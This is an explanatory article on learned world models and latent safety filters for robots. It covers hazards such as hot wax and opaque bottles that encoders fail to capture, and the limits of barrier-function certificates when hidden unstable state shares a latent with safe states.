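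Theorem 1 generalizes this to linear systems with a linear decoder and sufficiently varied actions. If the reconstruction error is zero, the encoder keeps every direction in which some sequence of H actions can move the state. If those directions include all the unstable and marginally stable modes, the condition in Lemma 1 holds.

A second theorem shows that, under some further assumptions, the directions that actions influence most line up with the unstable modes as the window length H grows. On the cart, ten steps after a push of 1, the push's effect on the lean has grown to 6.2 and its effect on the swing has shrunk to 0.001.

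Zero error is possible only if the latent and the true state each contain at least as many numbers as there are action values in the window. Toso and colleagues don't require zero error in practice, so the theorem motivates their image-based experiments but doesn't guarantee the results.

### A pole, a walker and a maze

The researchers tested the repair on three simulated systems. Each encoder received two consecutive images, the difference between them, and direct measurements from the simulator, and it produced a latent of 192 numbers. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, those measurements were the complete four-number physical state, so neither a poor sensor nor a small latent could explain a failure.

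The CartPole experiments used each trained model in three ways. Linear feedback treats the latent dynamics near the upright position as linear and computes the best response to small deviations. The other two methods plan with the cross-entropy method and gradient descent, replanning frequently. Each model was tested from ten starting positions, and a run succeeded if the system was close to upright and at rest after 300 steps.

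| CartPole training | Linear feedback | Cross-entropy method | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction + SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction + SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction + action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Linear feedback improved strikingly, but the cross-entropy planner balanced the pole from the SIGReg latents in all ten runs, so those latents must have contained some information about the pole's lean. Those models lacked accurate dynamics near the upright position. This failure is milder than the one in Lemma 2, but it still matters for safety proofs because a barrier function's rate condition depends on how the latent changes from moment to moment.

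Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, gives stronger evidence because the search planner failed there too. The planner was a variant of the cross-entropy method that starts its search from the actions of an already trained walking policy. Over ten trials, the robot moved forward an average of 14.43 meters when planning with the true simulator, 9.15 meters with the model with action reconstruction, and 0.06 and 0.66 meters with the two SIGReg models.

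PointMaze, in which a ball rolls to a goal through a U-shaped maze, has no unstable modes for a model to lose. With the cross-entropy method, the SIGReg model succeeded in 90 percent of trials and the models with action reconstruction in 90 to 100 percent, which fits the theory. All these results come from ten trials per setting and one random seed, so differences of one or two trials mean little.

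Action reconstruction also can't restore information that a frozen encoder has dropped. It was tested on CartPole with two pretrained image networks, training only a small network on top of each. One version using iBOT reached 100 percent success with linear feedback, but every version using DINOv2, the network in the Skittles robot, scored zero. The researchers found that DINOv2 exaggerated small movements of the cart and pole more than twentyfold, which made the upright position hard to model as a point of rest.

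### Hazards that the robot's actions cannot move

The theorem's guarantee covers only directions in which actions can move the state. It doesn't cover a child who runs across a robot's path, because no motor command moves the child.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) tested a similar case with a model that reconstructs one action at a time. The images showed two dots on a white background, one moved by the model's actions and the other moving at random. After training, the latent tracked the controlled dot and ignored the other. Both parts of the objective favor leaving out the random dot, because its position doesn't help reconstruct the action, and keeping it would increase the model error since its next position is unpredictable. The researchers acknowledge that their method may discard information that other tasks need, and consider this "a feature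 rather than a bug".

That is reasonable if the dot is a leaf blowing past, but the same training would also remove a moving obstacle. A stationary obstacle is easier to predict, but the action loss does not reward keeping it unless it changes how the robot moves.

The latent can also lose information about objects that actions move only occasionally. Boylan and Hokamp studied a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, so its actions affect the block only on contact. They tested how well a linear readout could recover the block's orientation from the latent, where a score of 1 is perfect. SIGReg scored 0.79, with 93.2 percent planning success, while their version of action reconstruction scored 0.51, with 86.7 percent. Replacing SIGReg with action reconstruction can therefore preserve information about an instability but weaken information about a nearby object. Toso and colleagues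 also trained a CartPole model with both losses, and it succeeded in every run with all three planners. Using both seems prudent, though neither specifically protects information about obstacles.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the latent instead. Training pushes what actions can change into 128 numbers and everything else into another 64, and the planner uses only the 128. With two irrelevant colored rectangles added to images of a two-jointed arm, the success rate was 48 percent, compared with 7 percent for LeWorldModel. The planner would also ignore a child, but the other 64 numbers could hold information about the child, and a safety filter that read all 192 might find it.

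### Merging states that move alike

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, go further and deliberately remove whatever doesn't affect control. They start from frozen image features, usually those of DINOv2, and train a second encoder that reduces each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. Its loss is a form of bisimulation without rewards. For two situations with latents w and w′, and actions a and a′ taken from the recordings, it pushes toward

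‖w − w′‖ = γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖

where T predicts the next latent and γ is a constant below 1. Situations that lead to similar futures get similar latents, whatever their backgrounds look like.

Dropping the reward makes the model reusable for new tasks, but it also means that labeling harm in the reward no longer helps. Suppose the engineers of the delivery robot add a large penalty for broken glass. Ordinary bisimulation would then separate the wet tile from the dry one. The reward-free version never receives the penalty, and because the robot moves the same way over both tiles, nothing in its training separates them.

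Giving every situation the same latent would also satisfy the equation, so the researchers add a term that keeps the latents varied. They exempt the direction of greatest variation from this term because in their images it mostly carried "background and layout information". The exemption doesn't erase that information, but training no longer protects it, and it could easily include a spill on the floor.

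The method made planning less sensitive to visual distractions, as intended. In PointMaze, changing the background or adding moving colored dots reduced the success rate of DINO-WM, which lacks the second encoder, by an average of 21.5 percent relative to its normal level. JEPA-Bisim had no average loss, and its normal success rate was almost the same (78 percent against 80). On the block-pushing task, with little training data, the success rate fell by an average of 47.6 percent for DINO-WM and 7.8 percent for JEPA-Bisim, although JEPA-Bisim started from a lower success rate (36 percent against 48).

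However, none of these changes was dangerous. The moving dots passed through the maze without touching the ball. If they had been solid and the recordings had included collisions, the ball would have moved differently near them, and training would have favored keeping them in the latents. So this kind of training tends to keep information about hazards that change how the robot moves, such as a wall, and to discard information about hazards that only cause harm, such as a wet tile under a tray of glasses.

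The paper's theorem has the same consequence. It bounds the difference in planning cost between two situations by a constant times their bisimulation distance. Ideally, that distance is zero for two scenes that differ only in their wallpaper, and also for the wet and dry tiles. But the original image features stay frozen, so a safety filter that used them directly might still detect the water.

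## A pan of wax and an opaque bottle: hazards the camera does not show

In the cases so far, the images or measurements included the hazard, and training determined whether the latent kept it. But a latent cannot keep information that never reached the sensors, however it is trained. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a robot task around a hazard the camera does not show, the temperature of a pan of wax. The 2026 revision adds another, the contents of an opaque bottle. In both tasks an extra sensor does register the hazard, so the researchers could compare a filter that has the information with one that lacks it.

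### A robot that leaves the pan on the heat

A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax passes 72°C. The researchers steered the arm up and down in 180 runs, which they filmed with a color camera and an infrared camera. They labeled a moment as a failure if the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. By then some of the wax has usually melted, so the color image also contains a clue that it is too hot.

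They trained one world model on color video alone and another on both color and infrared, and computed a latent safety filter for each, much as in the Skittles experiment. To test the filters, they gave the robot a default policy that holds the pan over the hotplate, so the wax was safe only if the filter took over and lifted the pan.

The filter lifted the pan off the heat in all 20 runs with infrared, but failed to do so in 17 of 20 runs (85 percent) with color video alone.

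The video-only filter took over earlier on average than the infrared one, so a late reaction doesn't explain the result. After taking over, its fallback policy kept the pan where it was. The video-only world model often predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a failure. In about 90 percent of the cases where the two models disagreed, the outcome was safe but the video-only model had classed it as unsafe.

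A simulation shows how a filter can end up with such a policy. A small vehicle starts cool on a hot plate and fails if it gets too hot. Infrared images show its heat at every moment, but color images show burn marks only after the vehicle has left the plate. A model trained on color images can therefore recognize failures only off the plate, and its filter learns to keep the vehicle there on the plate. The vehicle overheats, but no burn mark appears in the images. The filter with infrared makes the vehicle accelerate off the plate.

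### A spill that shows only afterwards

In the other task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty. Tilting the full one too far spills rice on the table. The camera can't show what is inside, but a touch sensor records how the bottle presses against it, which depends on the bottle's weight.

The filter checks movements before the robot makes them. A learned policy proposes the next 16 small movements, the world model predicts the result in eight frames, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill in each frame. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight movements and checks again. Otherwise it stops.

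The researchers recorded 50 runs in which a full bottle spilled, then checked the probability each model had assigned to the movements that caused the spill. The video-only model had assigned a probability below 0.2 in more than half of the runs.

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the wax an *estimation gap*, meaning that the latent doesn't determine whether the system is currently violating the safety requirement. The problem with the rice is a *prediction gap*, since the latent can represent a spill once it has happened but doesn't reveal in time that one is coming. In both cases, safe and dangerous states share a fiber. The fiber containing the full and empty bottles is contaminated for tilting.

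The difference matters because people can measure a prediction gap from the video afterwards, by counting the spills and checking how many the model missed. With an estimation gap, the video doesn't reliably show that anything went wrong, so the researchers needed the infrared camera even to label their recordings.

### An uncertain value and a missing one

Engineers have long controlled machines whose important quantities they can't measure well. In the classical approach, they list the state variables in advance, and a state estimator such as a Kalman filter keeps an estimate and a margin of error for each. Suppose the estimate for the wax is 66°C, give or take 4 degrees, and the margin grows by 1 degree for every second without a new reading. A controller that lifts the pan once the upper end of that range reaches 72°C will act after two seconds without a reading, and it would act sooner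 if the estimate were less certain.

A learned latent state might not include temperature at all, and if it doesn't, the controller gets no warning from a widening margin of error. Kim and colleagues call the classical case a known unknown and the learned one an unknown unknown.

That contrast is a little too sharp, because many world models predict a range of possible next latents, and the range can reflect causes the model doesn't represent. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses this range in a filter for a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The researchers varied the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. The filter plans for the worst outcome within a calibrated range of plausible ones, which reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

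They also tried a simulated block-sliding task with fixed physics, where the only uncertainty came from the camera's limited view and the model's errors. Under one task policy, failures fell from 39 percent with an ordinary latent filter to 18 percent with their method. The method relies on the recordings showing both outcomes, such as eggs that slid and eggs that flipped. It might therefore help with the rice, where spills are visible in the recordings, but it would probably do less for the wax, because overheating changes the color images so little.

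### How much an observation reveals about safety

To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y. This quantity is the *mutual information*:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly for camera images, so the researchers train a predictor Q and use its cross-entropy H(P, Q) instead. This is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that Q gave to the label that turned out to be true. Q can at best match the true probabilities P, and it otherwise does worse by an amount D(P ‖ Q) that is never negative. Hence

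I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(P, Q) + D(P ‖ Q) ≥ H(Y) − H(P, Q)

The right-hand side needs only labels and predictions. For Q the researchers use a *linear probe*: they freeze the encoder and train a simple weighted sum of its outputs to predict failure. Because the probe is so simple, it mostly measures what the encoder has already made easy to read. They then correct the probe's confidence on separate recordings and divide the result by H(Y), so that 0 means no uncertainty removed and 1 means all of it. The wax gave these results:

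| Sensor | Accuracy of the probe | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Color video | 0.870 | 0.221 |
| Infrared | 0.969 | 0.801 |
| Both | 0.979 | 0.853 |

Color video removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty, although it looks usable because its accuracy is only 10 points below infrared's. Accuracy misleads because a predictor can score well without using the image. If 80 percent of moments are safe, a probe that always assigns an 80 percent probability to "safe" is right 80 percent of the time. Its cross-entropy equals H(Y), about 0.72 bits, so it removes none of the uncertainty.

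The measure has limits too. It is a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that the information is present, but a low value doesn't prove that it is absent. A more complex probe might extract more. The probe also uses only the encoder's output for the current image, while the world model uses earlier images and actions as well. The wax figures come from just 40 recordings, four of them for the final measurement. And the calculation needs correct labels, so somebody must already suspect the hazard and have a sensor that detects it.

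### Testing the model's predictions

A filter depends on predicted latents as well as current ones, so Kim and colleagues add a rollout test. They give the world model a few real frames, let it predict 16 steps from the actions alone, and check whether it gets safe and unsafe outcomes right. They score this with F1, which combines false positives and false negatives into one number, where 1 is perfect.

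| Task and model | Rightly safe | Wrongly safe | Wrongly unsafe | Rightly unsafe | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, color | 64.3% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 26.0% | 0.927 |
| Simulated vehicle, color + infrared | 69.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 0.967 |
| Rice, color | 75.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 23.2% | 0.988 |
| Rice, color + touch | 75.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.991 |

On the simulated vehicle, infrared cuts the false alarms by more than half. On the wax, the model with infrared scored 0.986.

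The overall score on the rice task can hide a model's failure to predict spills. The video-only model scored 0.988, almost the same as the model with touch, but it gave a low spill probability to most of the movements that caused spills. The two models disagreed in at most about 1 percent of the predictions, and in those cases the model with touch was right three times out of four. Most rollouts are probably easy, because the bottle is upright or the rice is already on the table, so the few difficult moments have little effect on the average. Comparing the models only where they disagree, as Kim and colleagues also do, or only in the moments before a spill, shows the gap.

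### Infrared in training only

Fitting every robot with an infrared camera would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that receives only color images but has to reconstruct both the color and the infrared image from its latent. The infrared camera is then needed only during training. In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier example from 2017, which used thermal cameras to measure liquid levels while training a robot to pour from ordinary images.

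| Wax model | Runs in which the robot lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the filter took over (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Color + infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Color, with infrared in training only | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

With the repaired filter, the robot lifted the pan every time, and the filter's model scored 0.943 in the rollout test. But the linear probe, reading the output of that model's encoder, removed only 15 percent of the uncertainty, no more than it did with the ordinary video-only model. So the infrared training hadn't made the temperature readable from a color image.

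The model seems to have learned that wax heats up on the hotplate and cools when the robot lifts the pan. Any color camera can show whether the pan is up or down. That is enough to choose the right action but not to time it well. The filter with a real infrared camera waited until the wax was close to the limit, while the repaired filter took over earlier and at widely varying temperatures. Taking over early is a real drawback in a task that requires hot wax. The limit is also only about one standard deviation above the repaired filter's average takeover temperature, so these figures don't rule out that it sometimes acted too late.

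### What a camera-only robot can never learn

*Informed POMDP* gives the limit of this repair precisely. In that paper, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023) consider an agent that has extra information i during training but must later act on its history h, meaning everything its ordinary sensors have recorded and every action it has taken. Let f(h) be the latent, a the next action, r the reward and i′ the extra sensor's next reading. Training has fully succeeded when

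p(r, i′ | h, a) = p(r, i′ | f(h), a)

In words, the latent predicts the reward and the extra sensor's reading as well as the complete history would. They prove that such a latent, if the agent can update it step by step, is enough for the best policy possible from that history. The extra sensor can help the robot reach that policy's performance but not exceed it. The data processing inequality, a general rule in information theory, similarly implies that the latent can't contain more information about the temperature than the history does.

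Past observations provide a fair amount of information about the wax's temperature. The video shows that the wax has partly melted, and a model with memory can track how long the pan has been on the hotplate. Training with infrared data can teach the model how these clues relate to temperature.

Suppose someone preheated one of two identical-looking pans before the robot arrived, leaving one at 60°C and the other at 76°C. If the images and the robot's actions match, so do the latents. If both pans are equally common, a model trained to minimize the squared error of its temperature prediction would predict 68°C for each, which is below the limit even though half the pans are too hot. A classifier trained on the failure labels would do better, giving each pan a 50 percent risk. Even then, a robot that must avoid every failure has to lift the cool pan as well.

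Hu and colleagues likewise expect that predicting an extra sensor's reading helps when the robot can infer that reading from its own sensors, as it might infer an object's position from an image. They also describe an "imitation gap", in which a student robot with fewer sensors can't reproduce its teacher's actions. For example, a teacher with infrared could lift the hot pan at once and wait with the cool one, but a student with only a camera could not copy this.

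The missing information can lead a model to underestimate or overestimate danger. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents trained without such extra information underestimate future risks. The rice example fits this claim, but the video-only wax model mostly erred by classing safe outcomes as unsafe.

Indirect clues to a hidden property can also stop working. In *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models that handle images and text to compare pairs of video clips, for instance to say which of two bottles holds more liquid. The models averaged 66.4 percent when the property was visible and 49.8 percent when it was hidden, where guessing gives 50. Further training on video raised one model's score on the hidden properties to 67.4 percent. The researchers suspect that it learned indirect clues, such as the thickness of a stretched bundle of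 rubber bands. Time on the hotplate is a similar clue, and a stronger hotplate would make it misleading.

### A threshold that refuses nearly everything

For the rice, Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter's threshold without changing the world model. They wanted the filter to let through at most 12 percent of the movements that cause spills. Using the 50 recorded spills, conformal calibration set the threshold at the sixth lowest predicted spill probability, which was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the video-only model. The video-only model had predicted a probability of about 2 percent or less for six of the 50 real spills, so its filter has to block almost any movement that looks slightly risky.

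| Bottle | Color only: robot poured | Color + touch: robot poured |
|---|---|---|
| Full (50 runs) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (50 runs) | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12 percent target, and with 50 runs the excess could easily be chance, but they differed in what they refused. The video-only filter stopped the robot in 82 percent of the runs with an empty bottle, where there was nothing to spill. It allowed 7 pours with the full bottle and 9 with the empty one, a difference that could also be chance. Its decision is therefore almost no guide to whether the bottle is full, and the filter is close to a vacuous check.

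With touch, the decision depends on the contents, though the filter still refused 40 percent of the harmless pours. Zeng and colleagues also found that touch had limited benefits. After training, touch data improved their model's comparisons of how full two bottles were by 16.1 percentage points. On questions about a single clip, touch raised accuracy across all the hidden properties only from 63.3 to 66.5 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. A safety filter has the harder job because it has to judge one bottle without another to compare it with.

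Touch can also improve the world model's predictions. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), models trained on video alone tended to predict that objects would vanish or jump to another place. Adding fingertip sensors raised success rates by up to 35 percent in tasks such as pushing, wiping and stacking, but made little difference when the robot only reached through empty space.

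## A certificate that reads safe while the state becomes unsafe

Conformal calibration limits hazards only on average, but a barrier function is meant to rule them out. Engineers first used barrier functions on machines whose state they could measure or estimate, and now also compute them on latents. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use one to correct a robot's actions smoothly, whereas earlier latent filters switched abruptly to a fallback policy.

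A barrier on a latent needs two margins to guarantee anything about the true state. One covers model error, and the other covers how much safety varies among the true states that map to the same latent. The second margin can be infinite even when the first is zero.

### What a small model error guarantees

Finding and checking a barrier function becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, therefore proposed doing the work in a smaller latent and then transferring the guarantee to the real system. They summarize the model error in one worst-case number γ, such that for every state x in the region of interest

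‖ ∂E(x) f(x, u) − f_z(E(x), u) ‖ ≤ γ

Here E is the encoder, u the action the controller chooses based on the latent, f the true rate of change of the state, and f_z the rate of change the model predicts for the latent. The factor ∂E(x) converts the state's rate of change into the latent's, so γ is the largest gap between the latent's true rate of change and the predicted one.

Now take a barrier function φ that meets its rate condition inside the model, dφ/dt ≥ −αφ. Suppose φ changes by at most L when the latent moves by one unit. The real latent's speed differs from the predicted speed by at most γ, so the real rate of change of φ can be worse by at most Lγ:

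dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

If φ falls to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, and φ can't fall any further. The real system therefore stays in the region where φ is at least −Lγ/α, which is slightly larger than the region where φ is at least 0.

Earlier work used related margins. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows that a barrier keeps a system within a larger region under a bounded disturbance than it would without one. With a learned world model, the model error acts as the disturbance. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adapts barriers to errors in an explicit state estimate and tests them on a simulated Segway.

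Lutkus and colleagues give an example with two cars. The true state has six numbers, the position and heading of each car. Their hand-written encoder reduces these to three, the position of one car relative to the other and the heading of the controlled car. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus 5, so L is 1. A disturbance that the model leaves out can change the relative position at a speed of up to 1, so γ is 1. With α = 2, the margin is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, which guarantees that the cars stay at least 4.5 apart, the distance required for safety. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the controlled car still reached its goal safely.

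The example works because the latent determines the distance. To cover encoders for which it doesn't, Lutkus and colleagues define the *induced safe set* as the set of latents to which the encoder maps no unsafe state. A single unsafe state is enough to exclude a latent, however many safe states map to it too. Their theorem guarantees safety only if the whole region where φ ≥ −Lγ/α lies inside the induced safe set.

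That condition is correct but easy to overlook, because measuring γ doesn't show whether it holds. In another of their experiments, a network compressed the four numbers describing a cart and pole to two, and they noted that the state could move along a fiber without changing the function they used to prove stability. The cart and pole still settled down in their simulations, but their theory doesn't explain why.

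### When the model error alone is too large

With a learned encoder, model error can require a margin too large for the theorem to prove safety. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the theorem to a simulated drone that carries a load on a rigid rod through a gate. Their encoder compresses 16 numbers to 8, and three barriers on the latent cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The worst model error over 547 steps near the gate was 2.46. The vertical barrier needed an allowance of about 2.69 to cover an error of that size, but it had only 0.36. The allowances for the other two barriers were also too small, so the proof did not transfer to any of the three. Wu and colleagues blame this mainly on extreme swings near the edge of the training data.

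Their own method handles uncertain measurements by finding a lower bound for the barrier over all states consistent with the measurement, rather than evaluating the barrier only at the best estimate of the state. In 4.1 percent of evaluations, the check at the single estimate returned safe but the check over the full set did not. In simulation, the drone flew through the gate without a collision in all five runs with the new method and in one of five with single estimates.

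Better sensors would shrink the set of states consistent with a measurement, but they wouldn't shrink a fiber, because the encoder determines which states share a latent.

### An exact model of half a system

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian construct a system with no model error at all and a barrier that is nevertheless worthless. The true state has two numbers:

dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

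dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

One can think of x₁ as the opening of a valve that feeds a reactor and x₂ as the excess heat inside. The action u is the speed at which the controller opens the valve. An open valve adds heat at a rate set by b, and heat escapes at a rate set by a. If a is negative, the reaction feeds itself and the excess heat grows on its own. The constant c describes how far the heat moves the valve, and is zero for now.

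The encoder keeps only the valve, so z = x₁. True safety depends on both numbers:

h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ x₂

where ℓ measures how dangerous the heat is, and the reactor is safe as long as h is not negative.

Suppose a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5. The valve starts closed and the controller leaves it closed, so x₁ and u are both zero.

1. The latent model predicts dz/dt = u. Since c is zero, this is exactly how the latent moves, so γ = 0.
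2. The barrier is φ = 1 − z. The latent never moves, so φ stays at 1 and meets the rate condition for every α.
3. In one run the excess heat starts at 0. It stays there, and true safety stays at 1.
4. In another run the excess heat starts at 0.1. It grows as 0.1eᵗ, so true safety is 1 − 0.05eᵗ.

| Time | Latent (both runs) | Barrier (both runs) | True safety, no excess heat | True safety, heat starting at 0.1 |
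|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1,100 |

This is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which doesn't apply here. Enough heat makes the reactor unsafe whatever the valve's position, so every fiber contains an unsafe state and the induced safe set is empty. But an engineer who checked only the model error and the barrier's rate condition would find zero error and the condition satisfied.

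### Why another certificate or a monitor would not help

No function of the latent is a certificate for this system, so replacing 1 − z with another barrier would not help. A certificate has to assign one number to the latent 0, and that number can't exceed the true safety of any reachable state with that latent. But true safety in the second run eventually falls below any given number. By time 10 it has fallen to −1,100, so even −1,000 is too high, and any lower number fails later.

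A monitor that watches the latents and actions cannot distinguish the two runs, however it processes their full history. That history is all zeros in both runs, so the monitor does the same thing in both at every moment. It either raises a false alarm in the safe run or misses the failure in the other.

This applies to monitors with memory, monitors built from large neural networks, and monitors that compare predicted latents with actual ones, where the difference is always zero here. Another controller that reads only the latents wouldn't help either, because it would act identically in both runs. The engineers have to get information about the heat by changing what the encoder keeps or by adding a sensor whose readings bypass it.

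The proof shows that such a system exists, but not that learned encoders often produce one. Learned encoders could plausibly do so, though, because Toso and colleagues proved that an encoder can reach the minimum of a common training objective while discarding every unstable mode.

### Hidden, unstable and without a floor

The impossibility depends on each of three properties of the heat: it never affects the latent, it grows on its own, and it can lower true safety without limit.

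Suppose first that the heat nudges the valve slightly, with c = 0.01. The valve then moves a little differently from what the action alone would produce, and a monitor can work out the heat from the discrepancy:

x₂ = (dz/dt − u) / c

A monitor could in principle estimate the heat from the valve's speed, but the estimate is sensitive to noise. An error of 0.001 in measuring the speed becomes an error of 0.1 in the heat, as large as the initial excess in the dangerous run. Mootz and colleagues leave open how much noise and delay such a monitor could tolerate as the leak gets weaker.

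If a is positive instead, heat escapes, and the excess heat stays bounded as long as the valve's opening is bounded. A certificate is then possible, but it has to allow for the hottest state the reactor can reach.

The third property is less obvious. Keep the heat hidden and growing, but change the safety function to

h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ tanh(x₂)

The function tanh levels off at 1, so heat can now lower safety by at most ℓ. Heat might, for example, spoil a batch of chemicals that can't get worse once spoiled. The function φ = (1 − z) − ℓ never exceeds true safety, so it is a certificate. With ℓ = 0.5 and the valve closed, φ equals 0.5, and the reactor is certified safe even though nobody knows how hot it is. An unstable hidden quantity makes failure possible, but it rules out certificates only if the harm it can cause has no limit.

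A certificate can exist and still be of little use. With ℓ = 1.5, the same formula gives −0.5 for a closed valve. That value is still correct, because a hot reactor could reach a safety of −0.5, but it can't certify the cool reactor as safe.

Unbounded growth can also occur in systems whose full state is available. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier filter can keep its chosen safety function non-negative while its own corrections drive another part of the state toward infinity, which would not happen without the filter. Engineers can measure the growing quantity and design the filter to keep it bounded, and the paper gives conditions for doing so. In the reactor, the heat grows without any action by the filter, and the latent contains no information about it.

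### The price of a fiber

When the hidden part of the state stays within limits, a latent barrier can say something about true safety, and the question is how much margin it needs. Mootz and colleagues measure this with the *fiber defect*. They pick one reachable state x_z in each fiber as a reference and define

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x in the fiber

The defect is the largest amount by which true safety can drop below its value at the reference while the latent stays the same. It counts only states the system can reach, and states safer than the reference don't increase it.

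The *transfer bound* combines this with the margin for model error. Let D̄ be the largest defect of any reachable fiber. For a system that starts where φ is at least −Lγ/α,

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

The proof uses the result of Lutkus and colleagues that φ stays at or above −Lγ/α. It also requires the designer to choose φ so that it doesn't exceed the true safety of the reference state in any fiber. The true state lies in the same fiber as its reference, so it is at most D(z) less safe than the reference.

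For the reactor, Mootz and colleagues set b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, hold the valve at 0.5, and let the excess heat start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier 1 − z is always 0.5. The reference state has no excess heat, so its true safety is also 0.5. Over time the excess heat approaches 0.5/a, where a is the rate at which heat escapes.

With a = 0.8, that limit is 0.625, so the reactor is never hotter than the 0.8 it may start with. The defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and since the model error is zero, true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The hottest starting state has exactly this value, so the bound can't be improved. Slower cooling gives a different picture:

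| Cooling rate a | Upper limit on heat | Fiber defect | Barrier | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or below | none | infinite | 0.5 | no lower limit |

Worst-case safety reaches zero at a = 0.5, while the heat is still stable. A stable hidden quantity therefore guarantees a finite defect, but not safety. The barrier has the same value in every row.

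Computing the exact defect requires knowing which states are reachable. Mootz and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that requires only a limit on the starting heat, the rate at which it fades, and the strength of whatever drives it. For a = 0.8, this bound is 1.425, more than three times the true defect. Subtracting it from 0.5 leaves −0.925, so using this bound would fail to certify a safe reactor.

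The last expression in the transfer bound is negative whenever there is any margin, because φ may fall as low as −Lγ/α. To guarantee that h stays non-negative, engineers have to build both margins into the filter by enforcing the stricter barrier φ − Lγ/α − D̄. They must then check the rate condition again, because a controller that could hold the system inside the old boundary may not be able to hold it inside the new one. If φ never reaches Lγ/α + D̄, the certified region is empty and the check is vacuous.

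Computing the defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety, but logs from real robots often contain only safe or unsafe labels. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that with such labels the defect jumps to 1 as soon as a single fiber is contaminated, so it can't show which of two flawed encoders is better. They instead count the groups of similar latents in logged data that contain both safe and unsafe labels. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) prevents the problem by restricting the functions that the encoder can represent so that verification in the latent space stays sound, but this doesn't fix an encoder that is already trained.

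### Testing for the problem before training a controller

In a linear system, engineers can check in advance whether a certificate is possible. Let dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with latent z = Cx. They first find the directions in which the state can differ without ever affecting the latent. These are the directions v for which Cv, CAv, CA²v and so on are all zero. They then separate these hidden directions into modes that fade and modes that grow.

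Suppose true safety is h = wᵀx plus a constant. The system is *safety-detectable* through the encoder if safety doesn't depend on any hidden direction that grows, meaning wᵀv = 0 for every such direction v.

In the reactor with a = −1, the hidden direction is the heat. The heat grows, and each unit of it lowers safety by 0.5, so the test fails. If safety depended only on the valve's position, the test would succeed however hot the reactor became.

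This requires less of the encoder than the detectability condition of Toso and colleagues, which covers every unstable mode. For the cart with a pole and a hanging lamp, a latent that contains only the lamp's swing isn't enough to keep the pole upright. But a certificate is still possible with that latent if safety only means that the lamp doesn't hit a window.

Control theorists have a more general version of this idea, called functional detectability. A quantity is functionally detectable if its values converge in any two runs of the system with the same disturbances and measurements, even if the rest of the state doesn't converge. *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2023) proves that a stable estimator of the quantity exists exactly when this condition holds. The paper uses the idea to estimate the total load on a power network whose full state can't be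 recovered from its sensors.

Mootz and colleagues prove a similarly sharp division for latent barriers. If a linear system is safety-detectable, the fiber defect is finite, and every barrier that meets the conditions of the transfer bound carries over with a finite margin. If the system isn't safety-detectable, no continuous function of the latent is a certificate. The result assumes that the starting states and the visible part of the state are bounded, and that every hidden mode either grows or decays exponentially. It also excludes systems that become safer without limit in every run.

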